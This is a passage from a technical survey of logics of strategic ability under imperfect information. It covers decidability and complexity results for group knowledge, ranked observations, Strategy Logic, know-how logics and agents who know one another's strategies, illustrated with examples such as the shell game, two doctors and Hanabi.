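If both choose "in", the game goes on. In h₃ both players know that "out" would win, because player 1 has ruled out h₁ and h₂, and player 2 has ruled out h₁. They still cannot choose it safely. Player 2 cannot tell h₃ from h₂, so she would also have to choose "out" in h₂. Player 1 would have to match her there, and because he cannot tell h₂ from h₁, he would also choose "out" in h₁, where it loses. With longer sequences of signals, the same failure occurs with any finite number of layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows", as it did for the two generals.

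Berwanger and Mathew generalize the example to an equivalence. For any game and any history in it, they build a consensus game in which "out" is safe only in the state where that history ends. The players can win the consensus game if and only if they have common knowledge of the state after that history in the original game.

Deciding whether the players have common knowledge of the state after a given history is PSPACE-complete, and no algorithm can decide whether they ever attain it within a chosen part of a game. But it is easy to decide whether every gap in every play closes. This problem is complete for NLOGSPACE, a class inside P for nondeterministic algorithms that use only logarithmic memory.

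The reason is that general knowledge can replace common knowledge in this condition. Suppose that from some point in a play the players never regain common knowledge of the state. Then after each round there is a history, linked to the actual one, at which some player is unsure of the state. Two linked histories that end in the same state have the same continuations, and these continuations are again linked. Berwanger and Mathew use this to splice the histories where a player is unsure into one play on which, after every round, at least one player does not know the state. An algorithm can therefore search for such a play while comparing it with only one alternative at a time. It looks for a loop of pairs of different states where some player cannot rule out the second state.

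A game with m states has at most m² such pairs, so if all gaps close, none lasts longer than m² rounds. The bound has the right order of magnitude, because a game with 3m states can have a gap of m² rounds, even for a single player.

Once the gaps between moments of common knowledge are bounded, one can cut the play into slices that run from one such moment to the next. What the players saw before a slice no longer matters, because at its start everyone knows the state and knows that the others know it. An imaginary coordinator can then play a game of perfect information against Nature. In each round the coordinator picks a plan for one slice, in which every player acts on her own observations, and Nature picks one of the states in which the slice can end. Deciding whether the team can win is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions one can guess and verify in exponential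 time, lies between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME. If the team can win, it can do so with memory of exponential size.

Much of the difficulty already arises in a single slice. In one of Berwanger and Mathew's games, two players privately receive, bit by bit, the coordinates of a cell in a huge square, and each then names a tile. The two cells are always either the same, in which case the players must name the same tile, or adjacent, in which case their tiles must fit together. A winning strategy for the pair is a correct tiling of the whole square, whose side can be exponentially longer than the description of the game. The players' uncertainty links all the cells of the square into one chain, but the chain ends once they have named their tiles, because both then see whether they have won.

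The teammates in Dima and Ţiplea's game never regain common knowledge of the state after the start, so the condition excludes that game. Berwanger and Mathew believe that designers of distributed systems tend to meet the condition naturally by adding points at which all the components synchronise. They also quote Muscholl and Walukiewicz, who see no evidence that the undecidable constructions arise in real systems and no systematic reason to rule them out.

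### Actions that everyone sees

In poker, bridge and battleships, players hide their cards or ships but make their moves in the open. Belardinelli and colleagues define this class of games in their 2017 article on public actions. If the agents act differently in two states that one agent cannot tell apart, that agent must be able to tell the resulting states apart.

A history then consists of an initial state and a list of joint actions. Any two histories that look the same to some agent have the same list, so they can differ only in their initial state. A chain of look-alike histories therefore never contains more histories than there are initial states, however long the game lasts. In Dima and Ţiplea's game, by contrast, the chain after 100 steps has 101 histories.

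For every formula and initial state, the algorithm builds a finite automaton that reads the list of joint actions and accepts if the formula is true. To evaluate K_aφ, it follows the plays from all initial states in parallel and rules out an initial state as soon as agent a could have distinguished its play from the actual one.

Handling strategies requires a tree automaton, which processes each branch of a tree separately and cannot compare branches. In an ordinary tree of play, histories that look the same to an agent may lie on different branches, so the automaton cannot check that the agent's strategy is uniform across them. Belardinelli and colleagues use a tree that branches only on joint actions, and they label each node with the action the agent would take for each possible initial state. All histories that any agent could confuse are then at the same node, where the automaton can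 check uniformity.

Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL* with operators for individual, common and distributed knowledge. This is the same class as for ATL* alone with perfect information. The result holds for objective ability and for subjective ability, which in the article means Schobbens's version with general knowledge. The language can express shifting alliances in a three-player game of battleships, such as

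⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩◇⟨⟨{1,3}⟩⟩◇(lose₂ ∨ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇win₁)

Player 1 can first work with player 2 and then with player 3, so that in the end player 2 loses or player 1 can win.

The operator C_A in this article is based on chains of states, compared step by step, and not on chains of histories. The lamp example, where agent 2 sees the colour at step one and agent 1 sees it at step two, is a game with public actions because nobody has a choice. After step two the colour is common knowledge in the usual sense, but not under C_A. The proof can be adapted to the usual sense with a small change: the automaton also records, for each agent and each pair of initial states, whether the agent could have told them apart by now. It can then follow the chains at the end, because there are only finitely many initial states.

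### Agents who can be ranked

The third condition is that the agents can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as those below her. Whatever looks the same to a higher agent then also looks the same to a lower one. For a ranked group, the union of the members' relations is therefore the relation of the lowest member, and the intersection is that of the highest. Any chain of steps through the members' relations reduces to a single step in the lowest member's relation, so general and common knowledge both equal what the lowest member knows. Distributed knowledge is what the highest member knows. The guessers in the shell game are ranked in this way, with g1 above g2.

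Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, extended Reif and Peterson's result on ranked teams to ATL* by a general theorem, which shows that ATL* model checking is decidable on a class of games under two conditions. First, an algorithm can decide, for any game in the class, whether a given team can enforce a given goal that a finite automaton can recognise. Second, the class contains every game obtained by starting one of its members from a later state. The model-checking algorithm evaluates the innermost operators ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in every state, replaces them with new basic facts, and works outwards.

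This is the method for ordinary ATL. It works here because ability is objective and each operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ restarts the game from the current state, so the truth of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ depends only on that state. The members of A have perfect recall after the restart but cannot use what they saw earlier. The method does not work under the semantics of Jiang and colleagues, where members remember what they saw before an inner operator applies.

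Berthon and his coauthors apply the theorem to progressively weaker forms of ranking:

- The ranking may concern what the agents can infer from everything they have seen, instead of what they see in each state.
- This ranking may also vary from one history to another, so that different members are the best informed at different times.
- It may even disappear for a while, provided that in every play it returns again and again. In this case the method covers only formulas without nested abilities, and only goals that all the agents can observe. The basic facts that the algorithm adds for inner formulas may not be observable, so it cannot continue outwards.

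In all of these results, checking takes nonelementary time, even with a fixed ranking and no long chains of uncertainty left. *Quantified CTL with imperfect information* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2016) supplies the main tool and shows why. It represents a strategy as a set of labels on the tree of all histories, where two histories that look the same to the strategy must have the same label. "There is a strategy" becomes "there is a way to label the tree", and an automaton checks the labels. The algorithm removes one strategy at a time from the problem. To move on to a less informed strategy, it merges the histories that look the same to that strategy, an operation that Kupferman and Vardi had introduced under the name of narrowing. Merging erases distinctions that cannot be recovered, so the algorithm has to remove the better-informed strategies first. Each round can make the automaton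 exponentially larger, and the number of rounds grows with the number of ranks.

Without a ranking, the same language is undecidable. A strategy based on no observations must give the same label to all histories of the same length, so it can mark exactly the nodes on one level of the tree. A logic that can compare levels in this way and quantify over labels is already known to be undecidable.

### Strategy Logic

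ATL can express that a coalition has a strategy against all others, but not that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Strategy Logic can express this because its formulas can name strategies. One part of a formula introduces a strategy x ("there is a strategy x" or "for every strategy x"), and another assigns it to an agent. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) adds partial observation, which it attaches to strategies rather than agents. In this logic, ∃x° means that there is a strategy x that depends only on what the observation o reveals, so the same agent can see more in one part of a formula than in another.

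Model checking is undecidable for this logic because it contains ATL* with imperfect information. Berthon and colleagues prove that it is decidable for "hierarchical" combinations of a formula and a game, in which each strategy can use at least as much information as the strategies introduced outside it. One can recognise these combinations in linear time.

They illustrate the condition with three agents who have security clearances. Agent 1 has the lowest, agent 3 the highest and agent 2 one in between. Agents 1 and 3 want to keep a fact p true forever, and agent 2 is their adversary. The order of the quantifiers determines who may respond to whom:

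| Formula | What agent 3 may rely on | Hierarchical? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ □p | agent 2's whole strategy | yes |
| ∃x₁ ∃x₃ ∀x₂ □p | only her own observations of the play | no |

The second formula describes the more usual situation. It is excluded as written, but the argument that Berthon and colleagues use for Nash equilibria also covers it. Once all the other strategies are fixed, the last agent's strategy produces a single play. Suppose she sees the whole state and her strategy produces the play π. If she saw less, she could still produce π by taking, after any history that looks to her like a beginning of π, the action taken at that point in π. She can tell which point that is from the length of the history. So it makes no difference how much she sees, and treating her as seeing everything makes the second formula hierarchical.

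For the same reason, an algorithm can decide whether a game with ranked observations has a Nash equilibrium. The formula expresses that there are strategies x₁, …, x_n such that any agent who could reach her goal by switching to some y_i already reaches it. As written, it is not hierarchical, because a low-ranked agent's alternative y_i is quantified after the strategies of better-informed agents. But only one agent deviates at a time, so letting y_i use perfect information makes the formula hierarchical without changing the answer.

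The extended version, *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020), gives the exact complexity of checking. It assigns each formula a "simulation depth", which counts the nested steps that make the automaton exponentially larger. Checking hierarchical combinations of depth at most k is complete for (k+1)-EXPTIME, where the time bound is a tower of k+1 exponentials. Formulas about games of perfect information are always hierarchical, because all strategies have the same information, and the theorem also improved the known bounds for these formulas.

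### Uniform strategies as a property of pairs of plays

A strategy is uniform if the agent acts the same way whenever the plays so far look the same to her, so checking uniformity requires comparing plays. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, therefore leave strategies unrestricted and express uniformity as a condition in the formula where it is wanted. To do this, they add to Strategy Logic operators for distributed knowledge and a way to refer to all the plays that remain possible when only some agents have fixed their strategies. The same language can express that a strategy is memoryless, or that the agent knows it de re or only de dicto, so there is no need to choose a semantics in advance.

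Hyperproperties are properties that compare several runs of a system. They come from computer security, where one example is that two runs with the same public inputs always have the same public outputs. In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) compare Strategy Logic under imperfect information with HyperSL, a version of Strategy Logic in which every strategy can use full information but a goal may refer to several plays at once. They prove that checking problems in either logic translate into the other, as long as no claim about strategies appears inside a temporal operator.

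In one direction, each strategy x that should have the observation o becomes an unrestricted strategy with an extra condition. For every agent who might use x, and for every two plays in which that agent follows x while the others do anything at all, the condition is

(the agent's next actions are the same) W (the two plays look different to o)

where W is weak until. The game must first record everyone's last action in the state, so that a formula can refer to it. In the other direction, a goal that compares several plays becomes a goal about one play of a larger game, in which copies of the original run side by side. Each agent has a separate representative in each copy, and a strategy sees only the copy in which it acts. Partial observation here has nothing to do with anybody's senses. It keeps a strategy from adapting what it does in one play to what happens in another.

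Checking is undecidable for both logics, so the translations do not provide an algorithm, but they can carry a decidable case from one logic to the other. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) shows how useful ranked information can be for this. It starts from HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas quantify over runs directly. "On some run, agent i knows ψ" becomes "there is a run such that ψ holds on every run that looks the same to i". Adding that i knows that j does not know ψ requires further runs, because every layer of knowledge follows another link of the chain. A formula with a fixed number of runs can follow only a fixed number of links, so it cannot express common knowledge.

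To check such a formula, Beutner and Finkbeiner use a game in which one player builds each run step by step. Players who build the "for every" runs try to refute the formula, and the others try to satisfy it. A player must not see the runs that come later in the formula, or she could adapt to choices that should depend on hers. This rule ranks the players by how much they see, so an algorithm can solve the game. If the players trying to satisfy the formula win, it is true. The converse fails in general, because a player may have to commit to a step before she has seen enough of the others' runs, but it holds for formulas in which all the "there is" quantifiers come first.

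### What one message changes

All these conditions concern what agents happen to see. Agents may also tell one another things, and the effect of a message depends on how the game treats it. Take the shell game with an extra round between the hiding and the picking. The guessers act on their own observations, and three versions of the extra round are possible:

- Silence: both guessers wait.
- Taps: g1 may tap the table once or twice, as she likes, and g2 hears it.
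- Announcements: g1 may say "left" or "right", and the rules of the game do not allow a false statement.

| Extra round | Can the pair guarantee a win from the start? | Can g2, after a message about a ball on the left, know which shell to pick? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | no | there is no message |
| Taps | yes | no |
| Announcements | yes | yes |

With taps, the pair can agree that one tap means left and two taps mean right. Guesser g2's strategy is uniform because he hears the difference. But after one tap he does not know where the ball is, because what he has observed also fits a history in which the ball is on the right and g1 tapped once for no reason. So the pair can win together, but g2 cannot then win alone in the subjective sense. After the announcement "left", no such history exists, and the ball's location changes from distributed knowledge to common knowledge in the pair.

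The muddy children example in the article on public actions has the same problem. The father can announce that somebody is muddy or that nobody is, and Belardinelli and colleagues state that he has a strategy after which every child knows whether it is muddy. In round i, he announces that somebody is muddy exactly when child i is muddy. But their model allows either announcement in any state, so each child must also consider possible the history in which its own forehead is different and the father made the same announcements. The children therefore never learn anything, and the formula is false. The strategy works if the game excludes false announcements, for example by sending them to a state that everyone recognises as invalid. Belardinelli and colleagues do require truthful reports of hits in their battleships example.

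Sharing can also be an operator of the language instead of a move in the game. "After A shares, φ" is true if φ is true once the relation of every member of A is replaced by the intersection of all their relations. Members keep what they have learned after the coalition breaks up, unlike with the supervisor of the pooled strategies. But they share only what they know at that moment. Sharing at q_0 in the shell game is useless because neither guesser knows where the ball will go, while a pooled strategy wins from there.

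Some distributed knowledge does not become common knowledge when a group shares what it knows. For example, when the ball is on the left, the pair has distributed knowledge of the statement "the ball is on the left and g2 does not know it". Once they share, g2 knows that the ball is on the left, so the statement is false and cannot be common knowledge.

Pooling observations uses no resources, but explicit messages can be counted against a budget. If an announcement uses one unit and the pair has none, the third version of the game is the same as the first. If they have one unit and play the shell game twice, they can guarantee only one win. A limited budget does not make checking decidable if members otherwise act on their own observations, because Dima and Ţiplea's game is unchanged if we add announcements that exceed the team's budget. By contrast, a team whose members can exchange all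 their observations before every move can do whatever a pooled strategy does.

Private messages can make the chain longer. Suppose that the shuffler, who is not a member of the coalition, may secretly whisper the ball's true location to g2, and that g1 cannot tell whether he has done so. If the ball is on the left and he whispers, both guessers know where it is. But g1 considers it possible that there was no whisper, in which case g2 would consider it possible that the ball is on the right. The pair therefore has general knowledge of the location but not common knowledge. General knowledge is enough to win the shell game, because g2 picks alone, but it would not be enough for two generals who must attack together.

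*Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* studies games called A-cast systems, which allow such messages. Agents outside a set A may privately inform different members of A, while the members communicate by a form of broadcast within A. At the start, each of two members may therefore have learned something that the other cannot deduce, which is the information fork that makes distributed systems undecidable in general. The chains between histories can be long, but checking remains decidable for coalitions inside A because members still have to act alike after linked histories with the same first and last states. The result does not cover what the outsiders can enforce as a team, though they may be well informed.

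In the table, m is the number of states.

| Condition | Effect on group knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of the state always returns | no gap lasts longer than m² rounds | deciding whether the team can win is NEXPTIME-complete, testing the condition NLOGSPACE-complete |
| All actions are public | a chain has at most as many histories as there are initial states | 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL* with K, C and D |
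| Agents are ranked by what they see | common knowledge is what the lowest member knows, distributed knowledge what the highest knows | ATL* decidable, nonelementary |
| The ranking depends on the history | at each history, the members' information is still nested | ATL* decidable, nonelementary |
| Inner strategies see at least as much as outer ones | the observations of nested strategies are ranked, even if those of the agents are not | Strategy Logic decidable, (k+1)-EXPTIME-complete at simulation depth k |
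| Outsiders inform members of A privately, and members broadcast within A | chains may be long, but linked histories with the same first and last states require the same actions | 2EXPTIME-complete for coalitions inside A |
| Members can afford only some messages | what they announce truthfully to all becomes common knowledge, and gaps can reopen afterwards | undecidable in general |
| Members pool everything before every move | actions may depend on distributed knowledge | decidable, nonelementary |

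## 2017 to 2025: knowing how as a group, and knowing one another's strategies

Under the semantics of Jiang and colleagues, a coalition has an ability only if its members together know which strategy works. Their language has no operator for a coalition that has a winning move but cannot tell which one it is. ATEL can express this second kind of ability but not the first. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, put both kinds into one language, limited to what a coalition can do in one step, and gave complete axioms for how they interact with distributed knowledge.

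### A majority vote

The language has three operators. D_Aφ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ have their usual meanings, with ability taken as objective. The new formula H_Aφ means that coalition A knows how to achieve φ in the next state. In every state each agent casts a vote from the same fixed set, and the votes of all the agents determine which states may come next. The truth clause for H is:

q ⊨ H_Aφ if and only if A has a joint action such that, for every state q′ that no member of A can tell apart from q, φ holds in every state that can follow q′ when A takes that action.

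So A has distributed knowledge of the joint action de re. Naumov and Tao illustrate the operators with three agents, a, b and c, who vote left or right. p becomes true if the majority votes the correct way for the current state.

| State | Winning vote | a considers possible | b considers possible | c considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | left | x, y | x, y, z | x |
| y | right | x, y | x, y, z | y, z |
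| z | right | z | x, y, z | y, z |

Any two agents form a majority, so in every state every pair can enforce p and has distributed knowledge that it can. But the pairs do not all know how. Suppose the state is y:

- a and b cannot rule out x, where they would have to vote left. H_{a,b}p is false.
- b and c cannot rule out z, but voting right wins there too. H_{b,c}p is true.
- a and c can work out together that the state is y, so they vote right. H_{a,c}p is true.

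Agent b cannot tell any of the states apart, so he contributes a vote but no knowledge beyond c's. Agent c knows that "right" wins but needs b's vote, so she only has to tell him which way to vote. If H required general or common knowledge of the winning action, this pair would not know how to achieve p, because b considers x possible.

### Why distributed knowledge

Naumov and Tao hold that different situations call for different kinds of group knowledge. In the two generals problem, the generals need common knowledge. When members of a political faction meet in person and share everything they know, their distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge during the meeting, so it hardly matters which of the two is used. A panel of experts does best relying on its members' combined knowledge. Naumov and Tao chose distributed knowledge and left common knowledge for future research.

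The choice also decides which laws hold. The most important axiom for H is cooperation. If A and B have no member in common, then

H_A(φ → ψ) → (H_Bφ → H_{A∪B}ψ)

Suppose A knows how to ensure φ → ψ and B knows how to ensure φ. Together they can ensure ψ by voting as before, because pooling their information never adds a state in which those votes must succeed. Superadditivity holds under the semantics of Jiang and colleagues for the same reason.

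Coalition monotonicity follows from cooperation because every coalition knows how to achieve a tautology, much as it follows from superadditivity in Pauly's logic. The derivation works for any kind of knowing how with this property, so if monotonicity fails for such a kind, cooperation fails too.

Monotonicity fails when group know-how is based on common knowledge. In the shell game where the shuffler may hide the ball in his sleeve, g1 knows how to win alone, but the pair does not know how to win together. A logic of common know-how therefore needs different axioms.

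### The other axioms

For distributed knowledge, Naumov and Tao use the standard axioms. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○, they use Pauly's superadditivity, written in the same form as cooperation, and the law that no coalition can enforce a contradiction. Four more axioms involve H:

- H_Aφ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ: a coalition that knows how to achieve φ can achieve it.
- ¬H_Aφ → D_A¬H_Aφ: a coalition that does not know how has distributed knowledge of this.
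- H_A(φ → ψ) → (D_A⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○φ → H_Aψ): if A knows that φ will come true whatever anyone does, it may rely on φ in its plans.
- D_∅φ → H_∅φ: what the empty coalition knows is true in every state, so it will also be true in the next one.

The third of these covers cases where the members' pooled information concerns what is bound to happen. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, p is certain to come true, but each of two agents thinks they might be in a state where p is not certain. Together they can rule out both of those states, so they know how to achieve p, and any votes will achieve it.

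The axioms imply H_Aφ → D_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ, so a coalition that knows how to achieve φ also knows that it can. The converse fails for a and b in state y. The axioms omit Pauly's law that all the agents together can bring about whatever is not ruled out, because one combination of votes may have several possible results. For example, if chance decides whether the agents' votes lead to a p-state or a q-state, the agents know how to achieve p ∨ q but cannot enforce p.

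Agents in this logic remember only what the current state records. Suppose agent a first chooses which of two states to enter. The states look the same to her, but a different action wins in each, and once there she no longer knows which one she chose. At the start, H_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩○p is true, because she knows how to reach a state where some action wins. But H_aH_ap is false, because in neither state will she know which action that is. So the logic does not satisfy Jiang and colleagues' law that a coalition can ensure φ only if it can also ensure that it will know φ. *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (2017) gives complete axioms for D and H when agents remember their history. Its completeness proof has to construct entire histories, not just possible worlds.

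### Votes with a password

Naumov and Tao (2018) prove completeness in the full version of their article, using a voting mechanism that distinguishes being able to achieve something from knowing how to achieve it. Each state of the model carries a complete, consistent description of itself. An agent's vote consists of a formula that she wants to come true and a guess at the current state.

If the description of the current state contains ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ, then φ comes true provided that every member of A votes for φ and guesses the state correctly. If it contains H_Aφ, the votes alone are enough. A coalition that merely can achieve φ needs the correct guess, but it may not know which state it is in.

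The harder part of the proof is the case where a coalition A does not know how to achieve ψ, so that H_Aψ is false. The model then needs a state q′ that A cannot tell apart from the actual one, and a state r in which ψ is false and which may follow q′ however A votes. If q′ were chosen first, ψ might turn out to be inevitable from it, so Naumov and Tao build the descriptions of q′ and r together. They keep the two in what they call harmony, meaning that nothing in the description of q′ implies that part of the description of r is impossible. They go through the formulas one by one, and for each φ they can always add either "φ is not inevitable" to the description of q′ or φ to that of r without breaking harmony.

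### Plans of several steps and actions that only a group can perform

Most plans take more than one step. Logicians had already studied multi-step know-how for single agents, on the model of automated planning. In *Distributed Knowing How*, Liu and Wang extend it to groups and also change what a group can do. A group may perform three kinds of action:

- Actions that belong to the whole group. Nobody can move a heavy couch through a narrow doorway alone, but two people can if each handles one end.
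- Actions of its members or subgroups. If one mathematician knows how to prove a lemma and another knows how to prove a theorem from it, the two know how to prove the theorem.
- Combinations of independent actions by separate subgroups. A combination can have only those results that each of its parts allows.

No agent may take part in two actions at once. For example, if agent 1 has actions a and b, agent 2 has c, and the pair has the joint action d, then the pair can choose among six actions: a, b, c, d, a with c, and b with c.

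Agents outside the group do not affect the result, unlike in a concurrent game. When the pair acts to move the couch, it moves whatever anyone else does.

A strategy for a group G assigns actions to sets of states that G cannot tell apart, and each action must be possible in every state of its set. The group stops where the strategy assigns no action. The formula Kh_Gφ is true if G has a strategy under which it always stops after finitely many steps and φ then holds in every state that G considers possible. This means the group must recognise that it has succeeded. The agent in the windowless room can make the lamp outside flash, but she does not know how to do so in this sense, because she can never tell when the lamp is flashing.

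### Two doctors

In Liu and Wang's example of the third kind of action, a patient has two health problems, p and q. Doctor 1 can give treatment a, which cures p and may or may not cure q. Doctor 2 can give treatment b, which cures q and may or may not cure p. The treatments do not affect each other. If the doctors give both, the only result that both treatments allow is that the patient has neither problem.

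Liu and Wang then add uncertainty. Doctor 1 is sure that the patient has p but unsure whether he has q. Doctor 2 is sure that he has q but unsure whether he has p. If the patient had only p, Doctor 1 would need to use a treatment other than a, and if he had only q, Doctor 2 would need to use one other than b.

Neither doctor alone knows how to cure even the problem she is sure of, because the right treatment depends on the other problem. Together they can rule out the two cases in which the patient has only one problem. They then know that giving both a and b will cure the patient. The pair's know-how thus depends on pooling both information and actions.

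### Why cooperation fails

In this logic, Kh_Gφ ∧ Kh_Hψ does not imply Kh_{G∪H}(φ ∧ ψ), even if the groups G and H share no members. Liu and Wang give two reasons.

Two groups may need different numbers of steps to reach their goals. Suppose a trolley is in the first of three rooms in a row. One porter can push it only into the second room. Another can push it one room at a time as far as the third. The first porter knows how to get it into the second room, and the second porter knows how to get it into the third, but it can't be in both rooms at once. In a one-step logic, both groups' actions end at the same moment, so the next state has to satisfy both goals.

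The other reason is that two actions may be impossible to combine, even in a single step. If a door is half open, one person may know how to open it fully and another how to close it, but no state can result from both actions. In Naumov and Tao's games, every combination of votes leads to some next state, so two separate groups can never have such conflicting powers.

Without cooperation, monotonicity needs a separate axiom: if H contains G, then Kh_Gφ → Kh_Hφ. This holds because a larger group can rule out at least as many states and perform at least the same actions. Under other axioms, a group that knows φ already knows how to achieve it, by doing nothing, and Kh_Gφ implies Kh_G D_Gφ, since the group recognises its success.

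The most distinctive axiom is

Kh_G Kh_Gφ → Kh_Gφ

If a group knows how to reach a state where it will know how to achieve φ, it already knows how to achieve φ. This axiom fails for Naumov and Tao's H, which covers only one-step plans, because carrying out two such plans in sequence takes two steps. The first of the two mathematicians knows how to reach a state where the second knows how to prove the theorem. By monotonicity, the pair knows how to reach a state where the pair knows how to prove it, so by the axiom the pair already knows how to prove it.

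The proof of the axiom has to join strategies that may conflict. A second-stage strategy may pass through a situation where the first-stage strategy prescribes a different action, or it may return to an earlier situation and loop. Liu and Wang therefore cut each strategy down to the situations it passes through. They then order the second-stage strategies and use each one only for situations that earlier ones have not settled. The first-stage strategy comes last and covers the remaining situations.

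They prove their axioms complete and leave open whether satisfiability is decidable. In the model they construct to prove completeness, no combined action is ever possible, and every group relies on its own indivisible actions or those of its subgroups. Therefore, no set of formulas can force a group's know-how to come from combining independent actions, as the doctors' does. The language can express that a group knows how to reach a goal, but not how its members divide the work.

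### Knowing what the others will do

When a coalition has worked out a joint strategy, its members usually know that strategy and can use it to infer more than they could from their observations alone. In the shell game with taps, the semantics considered so far imply that g2 cannot tell from one tap where the ball is, although a real partner who had agreed on the code would know.

Logicians call a semantics uninformed if agents do not know one another's strategies, and informed if everyone knows all of them. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, point out that agents under the uninformed semantics do not know their own strategies either, since they cannot rule out plays in which they acted differently. Jiang and colleagues let agents remember their own actions, which fixes this if nobody changes strategy during the game.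 This fix makes it harder to rank agents by what they see, because a better-informed agent must then also observe all the actions of those below her.

Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, had already included the agents' strategies in the state, so formulas can express what agents would know if they were aware of some of the strategies in use. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, specify whose strategies each agent knows, which covers the special cases where agents know everyone's strategies and where they know no one else's.

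Their example is a version of matching pennies in which player 1 secretly places a coin and then player 2 secretly places hers. Player 2 cannot tell the two positions of the first coin apart, so no uniform strategy guarantees a match. But if she knows player 1's strategy, only one position is consistent with it, so she can act differently in the two positions and match any strategy player 1 uses.

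The example also exposes an inconsistency in earlier versions of Strategy Logic with knowledge. When evaluating what an agent knows, they consider other possible histories but keep everyone's strategies fixed. In effect, the agent knows all the strategies when reasoning about the future and none of them when reasoning about the past. In matching pennies, player 1 therefore knows at the start whether the coins will match, but no longer knows once both coins are on the table. The 2021 semantics avoids this by also varying the strategies that the agent does not know.

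Model checking is harder when agents are informed. It is undecidable for the 2021 logic even if the agents are ranked by what they see, a restriction that keeps several uninformed logics decidable. Under the uninformed semantics, what an agent knows after a history depends only on the game, but under the informed semantics it also depends on which other histories the known strategies allow. An algorithm therefore cannot work out what the agents know before choosing their strategies.

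Checking remains decidable if all actions are public. The algorithm again follows the plays from all initial states in parallel and records which pairs of initial states each agent still cannot tell apart. It separates a pair for an agent as soon as someone whose strategy she knows takes an action that this strategy does not prescribe in both plays.

### A hint to somebody else

An agent may know a partner's strategy without the partner knowing that she does. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, represent such layers of knowledge by an "information perspective", a set of strings of agents. If the string ba is in the set, b knows a's strategy. If aba is in it, a knows that b knows a's strategy, and so on. All agents know their own strategies. A perspective is truthful if the knowledge it attributes to agents is correct, so a truthful perspective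 containing aba also contains ba.

An agent knows whatever is true in every combination of strategies, perspective and history that fits what she has seen and what she knows about the strategies. Each history must also be consistent with the strategies she knows.

Sierra Miranda and Studer apply this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in ascending order and may give only a few hints. It is a's turn, then b's, then c's. Player a sees that b's leftmost card is a 1 and that c has a 2. She could tell b about the 1, and b would play it. Or she could tell c about the 2 and rely on b to work out that b must have a 1. Then b plays the 1 and c plays the 2, so one hint gets two cards played. Hanabi players call this a finesse.

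Suppose a's strategy is to tell b if b has no 1, and otherwise to tell c about the 2. If b knows this strategy and a gives the hint to c, b can infer that she has a 1, because a would otherwise have told her that she had none. If b does not know the strategy, she must consider it possible that a would have given c the same hint even if b had no 1, so she learns nothing about her own card.

It is not enough for b to know the strategy, because a must decide beforehand whether the hint is safe. The perspective in the table is assumed to be truthful.

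| What the players know about a's strategy | Will b know that she has a 1? | Does a know beforehand that b will know? |
|---|---|---|
| b does not know it | no | no |
| b knows it, but a does not know that she does | yes | no |
| b knows it, and a knows that she does | yes | yes |

In the middle row the finesse would work, but a cannot know this. The code of taps in the shell game depends on the same layers of knowledge. After one tap, g2 knows where the ball is if he knows g1's strategy, and g1 knows that he knows this if she knows that he knows her strategy.

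In this model, if b does not know a's strategy, she still considers it possible that she knows it. She can therefore fail to know something without knowing that she fails to know it, which the usual laws of knowledge rule out. The usual laws hold again if all the strategies are common knowledge.

### Agreement and common knowledge of the strategy

In binary consensus, two agents each start with a value, 0 or 1, and must agree on one of their starting values. Sierra Miranda and Studer take agreement to mean that the chosen value is common knowledge between them. (In Berwanger and Mathew's consensus games, the agents instead need common knowledge of the state.)

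Suppose that a and b have different values and have told each other their values over a reliable channel, so that both values are common knowledge. Agent a then chooses an output. Her strategy is to choose the smaller value, though she could have chosen the larger. She does not announce her choice, and b does not observe it. Let p mean that a has chosen 0. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that p is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is common knowledge.

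For one direction, suppose the strategy is not common knowledge. Then the information perspective is missing at least one of the strings ba, aba, baba and so on.

1. If ba is missing, b does not know a's strategy. She considers it possible that a took the larger value, so she does not know p.
2. If aba is missing, a considers possible a perspective without ba, in which b does not know p. So a does not know that b knows p.
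3. If baba is missing, b considers possible a perspective without aba, and so on for every longer string.

If any string is missing, so is one of the layers of knowledge that make up common knowledge of p. Conversely, suppose the strategy is common knowledge, and take any chain of situations in which each is one that some agent considers possible in the situation before it. At every step, that agent knows that a takes the smaller value, and the strategy is still common knowledge in the next situation. So p is true along the whole chain.

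Two assumptions limit what the theorem implies about consensus in practice. The first is that nobody observes or announces the result. If a announced her output over the reliable channel, it would become common knowledge even if b had no idea how she chose it. The second is that agreement is defined to require common knowledge. If both agents only had to output the same value, they would succeed whenever both took the smaller value, whether or not either knew the other's strategy. Under the first assumption, the theorem shows that an agent's decision can be common knowledge only if how she decides is common knowledge.

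### Checking formulas about knowledge of strategies

An information perspective can be infinite, since common knowledge of a strategy requires strings of every length. But if a formula has no common knowledge operator and nests knowledge operators at most k deep, it has the same truth value under any two perspectives that contain the same strings of length up to k + 2. The only temporal operator in the language is "next", so the truth value also depends on only a limited number of future steps. Evaluating such a formula therefore involves finitely many perspectives, histories and strategies, and model checking is decidable for these formulas.

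The proof does not provide a practical method. For the formula that a knows that b will know that she has a 1, k is 2, so strings of up to four agents matter. With three players there are 42 such strings and about 4.4 trillion sets of them. It is also unknown whether the proof still works if agents may consider only truthful perspectives possible.

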